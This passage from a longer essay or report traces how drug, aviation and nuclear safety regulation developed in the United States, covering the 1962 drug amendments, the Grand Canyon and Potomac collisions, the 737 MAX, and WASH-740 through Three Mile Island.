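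All this testing takes time and money. Seidman notes that Parke-Davis submitted a 27-page report when it sought permission to sell a new drug in 1938, and about 72,000 pages when it applied for approval of an anaesthetic in 1968. Regulatory delay deprives patients of a drug's benefits while they wait, and they also lose the benefits of drugs that companies decided not to develop because of it.

Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure how much the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted this number from the size of the market and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new chemical compounds a year, nearly the same as before, but the actual number was 16. He attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

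Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors gained experience with them, but on the whole they hardly fell. He also used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations to count drugs that might be ineffective or no better than something cheaper. These made up 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The share fell, but little money was wasted on such drugs in either period.

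He estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition, but saved at most $100–150 million by not buying ineffective drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all the drugs they bought.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. The model uses only 15 yearly observations. The disaster and the law came at almost the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate their effects. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. A comparison with Britain partly addresses this objection, because thalidomide was on sale there. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. The main calculation leaves out safety, and Peltzman accepted that it does not suit unusually harmful or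 unusually beneficial drugs. When he analysed these separately, he still found a net loss, but Seidman calls that part highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

FDA officials attacked Peltzman's study at Senate hearings in 1973, saying that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the choice of "important" drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a decline. The officials also refused to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britons had and Americans lacked. This missed much of Peltzman's argument, because he could not name drugs that companies had never developed.

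The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors. British doctors considered many of the drugs missing from the United States important, while American doctors mostly hadn't heard of them. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being stricter than Britain, though he wanted to reform the system, not repeal it. Seidman learned from FDA staff that one distrustful official had been able to block heart drugs, and that the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. By 1974 a senior FDA official had withdrawn the claim that Americans were missing nothing.

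Practolol, one of the missing heart drugs, shows how hard it is to weigh the harms and benefits of delaying approval. Peltzman mentioned it at the hearings as a drug that Britons could get and Americans could not. In the mid-1970s its maker withdrew the tablets from general use because they had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, so a delay that counted as a harm in 1973 would have counted as a benefit a few years later.

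Generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, give a simpler test, because doctors already know that the original works. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports that by 2015 the FDA was taking a median of 42 months to approve a generic. A generic cost only 6% less than the branded drug when it was the only one on sale, but 48% less when there were two. After the agency made competition a priority in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Drug prices, which had risen by 3.7% relative to other prices over the previous two years, fell by 1.5% over the next two. They fell by a further 5.1% in the two years after that, although approvals had slowed to 61 a month, so the falls probably had other causes too. Still, the delays are hard to justify, since they kept cheap copies of familiar drugs from patients.

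### Why regulators fear approval more than delay

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 patients a year and kill 50. If the FDA approves it, 50 families may trace a death to the drug and to the officials who allowed it. If the agency waits a year, the 1,000 patients whom the drug would have saved die of their disease, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the FDA. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study, even when the delay kills more people than it saves.

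Congress reinforced this incentive. Seidman quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, as saying that there had been too many hearings criticising approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding a drug back, and she deserved it, but it is hard to think of an official who became as famous for approving a good drug quickly. The FDA also began sending more decisions to outside advisory committees, and one official admitted that this was partly to spread the responsibility.

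The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs faster. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that the industry's influence on the agency was 1,000 times greater than that of consumer groups. Companies know what a delay costs them, and patients who have organised around a disease know which drug they are waiting for, so they can show how delay harms them. Harvard Magazine describes patient groups and investors who blame the FDA for slowing innovation. The bias towards delay is therefore probably strongest when the people who would benefit from a drug do not yet know that they will fall ill, or when no company has yet developed it.

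### Loosening the rules without a disaster

Congress tightened the rules in 1938 and 1962, each time after a disaster, and has loosened them more gradually since. In 1992, the year accelerated approval began, it passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies help pay for reviews and the FDA must meet targets for how quickly it completes them.

The evidence on whether faster review made drugs less safe is mixed. Mulligan cites 2008 work by Philipson and colleagues, which found that the 1992 reforms brought large gains to patients and companies with little loss of safety. The same year, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard historian of the FDA, and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had safety problems more often after going on sale than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the result. Both findings could be correct, since faster review may be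 worthwhile on average even if a fixed deadline leads to some hasty decisions.

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would now by default require one rigorous trial before approving a new drug. It had generally expected two since the 1960s. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) explains that the second trial was meant to confirm that the first result was not a fluke. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to help in a single trial. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600.

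The change is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA had already approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single study over the previous five years. Most of these treated cancers, rare diseases or other serious conditions. Janet Woodcock, who led the agency's drug centre for more than 20 years, supports the new policy and expects it to matter mainly for common diseases, where a mistaken approval would expose the most people. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies used to have to explain why one trial was enough, and now the FDA must explain why it wants a second.

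Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed all novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that approvals were based on steadily fewer studies. He warns that this may speed up access but weakens the evidence for safety and effectiveness. He did not test whether the drugs with fewer studies were worse for patients, which would be more important to know.

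Makary and Prasad did not need a new law, because the 1962 amendments require "investigations" without saying how many. Officials can therefore change the standard much faster than Congress can, in either direction. In October 2026 the FDA also introduced a new plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) describes it as part of a wider "reset". Makary no longer runs the agency, which entered December under an acting head, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). She or a successor could bring back the second trial even if no new poisoning prompted the change.

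## Aviation: licensing, crash investigation and near-miss reports

American aircraft makers and airlines spent the early 1920s asking Congress to regulate them, whereas drug makers fought the bill that became the 1938 Act. Congress passed an aviation licensing law in 1926, when the country barely had an airline industry. Most of the detailed safety rules came later, as investigators worked out why particular aircraft had crashed.

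### Why the industry asked for rules

Before 1926 an American needed no federal licence to build an aircraft or sell rides in one. Barnstormers toured the country performing stunts and taking up passengers, and according to an industry yearbook they were responsible for 66% of the fatal accidents in 1924. Companies hoping to run scheduled services had to win over a sceptical public. The early airlines also had no liability insurance and no network of airports and marked routes, according to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*.

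Federal rules seemed likely to help with all of this. With government licences, passengers and insurers would know which pilots and aircraft to trust. The government could also provide beacons and weather reports, so the industry was asking for support as well as supervision. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors" its own regulation. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, considers this hyperbole, probably meant to liven up a congressman's speech, but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules.

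Several bills still failed, because manufacturers distrusted one another and defenders of states' rights disliked federal control. Then, in 1925, Congress decided to pay private contractors to carry the mail, which drew large investors into aviation. Downs thinks this made some kind of federal regulation inevitable. That September a Navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. To regain control of the issue, President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month. Congress based much of the new law on the board's advice. The law dealt mainly with civil flying, although a military accident had helped create the opportunity to pass it.

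The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the US secretary of commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and set traffic rules. He could demand the drawings and calculations behind a new design, and he could accept reports from a manufacturer's own employees in place of a government inspection. He could also suspend or revoke a certificate, though the holder had a right to a public hearing. The Act required him to investigate accidents and publish their causes. It also made it his duty to "foster air commerce", so he had to both promote the industry and police it.

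William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had helped to write the Act, issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926. They required every aircraft in interstate commerce to have a licence and an identification number, and its pilots and mechanics to be licensed, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's US regulator. Those who applied by the deadline could carry on as before until July 1927 while officials considered their applications, but anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine.

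The Act was partly a response to harm, because people had been dying in small crashes for years. But no airline disaster had forced Congress to act, and it did so early, while the industry was small and the rules were easy to impose.

### The Grand Canyon collision

American air traffic more than doubled in the decade after the Second World War, but controllers had radar only near large airports. Elsewhere, in clear weather, pilots had to look out for one another, a practice called "see and be seen".

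On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. TWA planned to cruise at 19,000 feet and United at 21,000. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* explains how they came to fly at the same height. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, but a controller refused because the United flight would cross their path. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, and he agreed. That clearance made the pilots, not the controllers, responsible for avoiding other aircraft.

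One aircraft was flying a thousand feet above the clouds, which put it at 21,000 feet. By about 10:13, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that it and a second aircraft were both at that height and expected to reach the same line on the map at 10:31. The rules did not require him to warn the pilots, and he did not. The two aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon at about 10:31, killing all 128 people on board.

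Officials had plenty of warning. Aircraft had collided in midair over the United States 80 times from 1950 to 1955, though none of these collisions involved two large airliners. A 1948 plan for better navigation equipment had fallen behind schedule because of budget cuts and a dispute between civil and military officials over rival systems. A government study, the Harding Report, found that the need for better traffic management had become critical, and in February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to draw up a plan. That month Jerome Lederer, director of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that "no greater evil could befall aviation" than a fatal collision between two large airliners. Members of Congress had also begun hearings that covered air traffic control (FAA, 2022).

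Reform moved faster after the collision. Civil and military officials settled their quarrel within two months, and in August 1957 Eisenhower signed a law to modernise the airways. Curtis had by then recommended an independent aviation agency, but Congress had not created one when two more airliners collided with military jets in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower asked Congress on 13 June to act swiftly, in a message reproduced in the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. According to *Air Law*, a law-review note on the Act, several groups had already studied the problem, but it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress.

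The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 moved air safety out of the Commerce Department and into a new Federal Aviation Agency, whose head reported directly to the president. The agency was later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration. A separate board continued to investigate accidents.

As with the medicines laws, reformers already had a proposal before the Grand Canyon collision. Aviation experts had predicted almost exactly this accident, whereas the drafters of the 1930s drug bills had not planned for a case like Elixir Sulfanilamide. Congress knew enough to act before the collision but did not feel enough urgency to pay for a solution.

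Midair collisions continued under the new agency. In December 1960, United and TWA airliners collided again, this time over New York, killing 134 people. A collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and the next year Congress ordered airliners to carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and can issue instructions to climb or descend.

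### From certificate to compulsory repair

Regulators try to prevent failures before an aircraft enters service. A manufacturer must first obtain a type certificate, which means the regulator has accepted the design based on calculations, ground tests and test flights. The regulator also approves the factory and certifies each aircraft that leaves it. Airlines, pilots and mechanics also need certificates.

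For an airliner, any system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this number from past accidents. Airliners were having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk equally among them:

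(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The designer must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. So even the test an aircraft must pass before it carries passengers is based partly on lessons from earlier crashes.

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It has been fully independent of the regulator, the FAA, since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA's rules and approvals. Its staff study the wreckage and flight recorders, with technical help from the manufacturer and the airline, and the board publishes a probable cause and recommendations. It does not decide who should pay, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but witnesses have less reason to be as guarded with investigators as they would be with opposing lawyers. In The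 Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, who now heads the Flight Safety Foundation, says the purpose of an investigation is to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence. The board's weakness is that it can only make recommendations, which the FAA may reject.

Near misses can provide the same lessons as crashes without the deaths, if people report them. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

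NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licences. NASA's analysts first look for urgent hazards and alert the people who can deal with them. They then combine reports of the same event, remove anything that would identify the reporter and add the result to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

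If a design proves dangerous, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which orders every owner of that model to inspect, repair or modify it by a deadline. An owner who ignores the directive cannot legally fly the aircraft. For problems with training or procedures, the FAA can change its operating rules.

In 1944 more than 50 nations met in Chicago to plan for international flying after the war. They could not agree on who could fly which routes, but they agreed on common technical standards. The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a United Nations agency. It sets standards for licences, aircraft and accident investigations, and national governments enforce them. Some officials and companies now want a similar body for AI.

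### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of being killed, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a drop of about 97%. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US airline had a crash that killed dozens of people.

Regulation accounts for part of the improvement in air safety, but nobody can say how much. Jet engines are far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines had their own reasons to buy them. Weather forecasts and flight simulators have also improved. Airlines lose customers after a crash, and pilots share the danger with their passengers, so the industry would have made flying much safer even with weaker rules. But some airlines did not install collision warnings until Congress required them to.

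Comparing countries also provides some evidence about oversight, because airlines everywhere buy much the same aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record and found that passengers in the worst group faced about 36 times the risk of those in the best. Better oversight probably explains some of the gap, but countries with strong regulators also tend to have better airports, training and maintenance, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. The results also partly reflect two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, of an aircraft that American regulators had approved.

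### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In each, a sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The FAA had certified the MAX, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The 1926 Act had allowed a similar arrangement. Delegation makes use of a firm's knowledge of its own product, but Boeing still paid these employees, and it was rushing to compete with a new Airbus.

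The House transportation committee described the results in a 2020 report. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds, so it rated the malfunction as less than catastrophic. That rating let Boeing design MCAS to act on a single sensor, despite the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

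Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to the symptoms but did not mention MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA grounded it two days later, after most other countries had done so.

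The MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months, with software that compares readings from two sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law kept delegation, which had worked tolerably for many earlier aircraft. Abolishing it would have required the FAA to hire many more engineers. The MAX case suggests that approval protects the public only if the regulator can still check the manufacturer's most important assumptions itself.

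### The collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

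The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), puts much of the blame on the design of the airspace. The FAA had placed a helicopter route beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the east bank of the river at 200 feet, the highest altitude allowed, would pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane. Controllers relied on the helicopter pilots to see and avoid the other aircraft, almost 70 years after the Grand Canyon collision had shown the limits of that method.

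That night one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. He told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but one of them pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds while he was speaking, so they did not hear the words "pass behind". They said they had the jet in sight, though they had not positively identified it. They were also flying too high, at about 278 feet, and the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

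Several organisations had been recording close approaches between helicopters and airplanes near the airport for years:

| Record | Period | Close approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 |
| Reports to NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 |
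| TCAS instructions to climb, descend or level off | 2021–2024 | 78 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 85 |

The largest figure overstates the danger, because it includes aircraft whose pilots could see each other and had agreed to keep apart. The 85 closest radar encounters are harder to dismiss, since they happened about twice a month. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA that the airport needed better separation between airplanes and helicopters, after flying about 300 feet above a helicopter.

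Anyone who looked at only one record could easily miss the warning. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all told the NTSB that they had not identified a heightened risk of collision there. Below about 900 feet, where the danger was greatest, TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend, and the airport had fewer of these alerts per flight than the national average. The Army had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, and the FAA did not routinely add up the radar encounters. Confidentiality encourages people to report near misses, but it probably also made the pattern harder to see, because outsiders could read some of the pilots' and controllers' reports only as anonymous summaries. Such summaries can hide the fact that many near misses happened in the same place.

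Better analysis would not have been enough, though. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns, and the NTSB found that the FAA failed to act on recommendations and did not carry out the regular route reviews that its own rules required.

After the crash, the FAA immediately closed that stretch of the route, then removed it from the charts in March 2025. The FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026) made the restriction permanent in January 2026. Helicopters may now enter the area only for essential work such as medical emergencies, law enforcement and presidential transport. The agency skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect, arguing that a delay could lead to a similar accident.

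In March 2026 the FAA also stopped controllers around major airports from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart by sight. OPB's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026) reports that two close calls, at San Antonio in February and Burbank in March, led to the change. The FAA responded to these close calls with a national rule within weeks, but only after 67 deaths had made officials pay attention to near misses.

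Congress has been slower to act. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* recounts that the NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB's simulations of the accident suggest that a newer collision-avoidance system that used this information and worked at low altitudes would have cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. The Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring ADS-B In in December 2025, but the Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing costs and security, and the bill failed in the House by one vote. In April 2026 the House passed its own version by 396 to 10, which the victims' families thought too weak, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

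The Army's own investigation, published in October, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that this finding put new pressure on the negotiators. On 17 November senators announced an agreement to require the equipment on civilian aircraft. But The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that they still had to settle the rules for military aircraft, one of which had been involved in the crash. By then, almost 22 months after the collision, the FAA had changed its rules several times, but Congress had not passed a law.

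### Why learning from crashes was bearable

People in aviation learned much of what they know from fatal accidents, and society tolerated this partly because each accident did limited harm. The worst on the FAA's list of collisions, between two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Other aircraft could still fly afterwards, and airlines and regulators could carry on and correct the mistake, as Wildavsky's trial and error requires.

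In the early decades, accidents were also common enough for investigators to see patterns. They could usually find the cause, because a crash leaves wreckage and recordings in a known place. Manufacturers build many copies of each design, so a fault found in one aircraft can be repaired in all of them. Regulators know who owns each aircraft and can ground a whole fleet in a day, although they did not ground the 737 MAX until after a second crash.

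Crashes are now too rare to reveal most dangers in time. Reagan National Airport handled over 900,000 flights between October 2021 and December 2024 without a collision, despite having a dangerous helicopter route. As flying becomes safer, regulators have to learn more from near misses, but nobody is forced to act on them.

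## Nuclear power: licensed from the start

Congress began requiring licenses in aviation while the airlines were still small, but it required them for nuclear power before any American company had built a power reactor. The officials who wrote the first safety rules had no reactor disasters to learn from, so they had to work out on paper how a plant might fail, and they prepared well for some failures but hardly at all for others.

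### Why the licence came first

The United States built its first large reactors during the Second World War to make plutonium for bombs, so the government owned the plants, the fuel and the secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept them under government control by setting up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and barring private companies from owning reactors. A year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress already knew the technology was dangerous. The rules that followed were written in anticipation of reactor accidents, but radiation had already killed many people.

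The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors if they had a licence. This relaxed the law, which had previously barred them altogether. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change more to fear that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race" than to a shortage of electricity.

A company needed the AEC's approval twice, first to build a plant and then to operate it. It could begin building once its plans gave "reasonable assurance" of safety, even if some technical questions remained open. This gave engineers time to find answers, but by the time the AEC checked the finished plant, the owner had paid for a whole power station, which made refusal very expensive.

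### A regulator with two jobs

The 1954 Act required the AEC to promote nuclear power as well as to protect the public from it. Willard Libby, a commissioner, feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The conflict appeared almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to show the report to Michigan's governor. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking, although his staff were still reviewing the application.

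The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction. One of the three admitted that they would not ordinarily approve construction before settling the safety questions, but said waiting might delay a very important programme. The reactor, Fermi 1, partially melted down in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked its coolant, though nobody was hurt.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, responded to the 1956 decision with three reforms. They gave the advisory committee permanent legal status, made its licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because Anderson attached them to an insurance bill that it badly wanted.

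### The 1957 worst case and the liability cap

Private insurers were offering up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get. Reactor makers thought this was far too little. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more cover.

Anderson asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to study how much damage an accident could do. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, in March 1957. They imagined a reactor that was about 30 miles from a major city and had built up a full load of radioactive material after running for 180 days. In the worst case they considered, half of this material escaped. They estimated that the accident would kill between 0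 and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and do between $500,000 and $7 billion of damage, depending mainly on the weather.

The researchers had much more trouble estimating how likely this was. *Controlling the Atom*, a history published with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor, describes three methods they considered. Reactors had not run long enough to give useful accident statistics, and nobody had enough data to calculate the chance from the failure rates of parts. That left expert opinion. Some experts refused to give a number, and the others guessed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. With the highest guess, 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the expected toll was:

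100 × (1 / 100,000) × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

One expert guess implied that each American had about a 1 in 50 million chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 5,000 for a car accident. The lowest guess implied a risk 10,000 times smaller. The researchers warned that the experts' numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the insurers' $60 million and limited the industry's liability to the total. Walker and Wellock call Anderson's choice of $500 million rather arbitrary. The total was 8% of the worst-case damage of $7 billion. No utility could have paid that much anyway, so the Act probably made victims better off. But it also confirmed that the threat of lawsuits would do little to prevent a catastrophe, which left prevention to a regulator that was also promoting the industry. Congressman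 Chet Holifield, the only member of Anderson's committee to dissent, called the Act a subsidy.

Congress has since extended the Act to 2065 and moved most of the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners. After a large accident, every owner must now contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion, so each company has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

The AEC updated WASH-740 in 1965, when companies were planning much larger reactors. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. A contractor working from the little data available could not rule out a rate of one major accident in every 500 years of reactor operation. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) points out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents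 a year. The AEC did not publish the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups was threatening to sue for it.

### Containment and defence in depth

A reactor splits atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat for days. If the core loses its cooling water, it can melt and release that material.

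The AEC first relied on distance. In 1948 its advisers proposed an empty zone around each reactor, whose size depended on the reactor's heat output:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 10-megawatt reactor needed an exclusion zone with a radius of one mile. A large modern power station, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need a radius of 17 miles. Utilities wanted plants near their customers, so designers began enclosing reactors in strong, gas-tight containment buildings instead of relying on distance. General Electric set the precedent in the early 1950s with a steel shell around a test reactor in New York State.

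Containment became the last layer of what engineers call defence in depth. The metal tubes around the fuel hold in most of the radioactive material, a thick steel vessel surrounds the core, emergency pumps supply water if normal cooling fails, and the containment building encloses all of these. These layers can protect the public even when nobody has predicted how an accident will begin.

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity, although no plant with a long operating record produced more than about 200. In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that if the core of such a large reactor melted, it might burn through the floor of the containment building, so protection depended mainly on the emergency cooling. In 1970 and 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, and about 90% of the water ran out through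 a broken pipe without reaching the core.

The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result did not prove that the cooling would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the congressional committee, because it feared licensing delays and was seeking support for more breeder reactors. It later held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling, where its own experts disagreed in public. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and for research and development to another agency. Congress had considered such a split in 1957, but its advisers thought too few qualified people were available to staff a separate regulator.

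### Small faults at Three Mile Island

The AEC's safety analysis focused on a sudden break in a large pipe. General Electric had warned in the 1960s that small mishaps could also lead to a serious accident, though it was then arguing for weaker containment requirements.

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to calculate the risk properly. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of individual parts can combine. Wellock reports that the commissioners expected a meltdown probability of about one in a million per reactor per year. The 1974 draft put it at 1 in 17,000, or about one meltdown every 170 years among 100 reactors. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several backups at once. The study correctly identified the kind of accident to worry about, but critics attacked its data and its summary,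 which compared nuclear accidents with far better understood risks such as plane crashes. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused one of its reactors to shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators saw a rising water level on one gauge, concluded that the system had too much water, and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

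The containment building held, and Walker and Wellock report that fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. They also report that studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer due to the accident. Engineers had designed the building for a large pipe break, but it also worked in an accident involving a stuck valve and a misread gauge, much as the 1938 drug law helped against thalidomide, a danger it was not written for.

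Sharing the lessons of an earlier near miss might have prevented the meltdown. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also interfered with the emergency cooling. They were lucky, since the reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that both the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had investigated, but neither had told other plants how operators should respond. An engineer at the manufacturer had written that fuel damage was "quite possible, perhaps probable" if the same thing happened at full power.

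### Inspectors from rival companies

President Carter appointed that commission, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, within two weeks of the accident, under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its *Attitudes and Practices* blamed people more than equipment, concluding that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It found problems with the operators, the companies' managers and the NRC itself. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the five NRC commissioners, but Carter kept them and strengthened the NRC chairman's powers.

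The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It demanded better training and control rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. It also set up an office to study problems at working reactors. Owners must now telephone the NRC within hours of a serious event and send a written report within 60 days. These reports are compulsory and name the plant, unlike aviation's voluntary reports, which hide the reporter's identity. Such a rule is easier to enforce with about 100 reactors than with hundreds of thousands of pilots.

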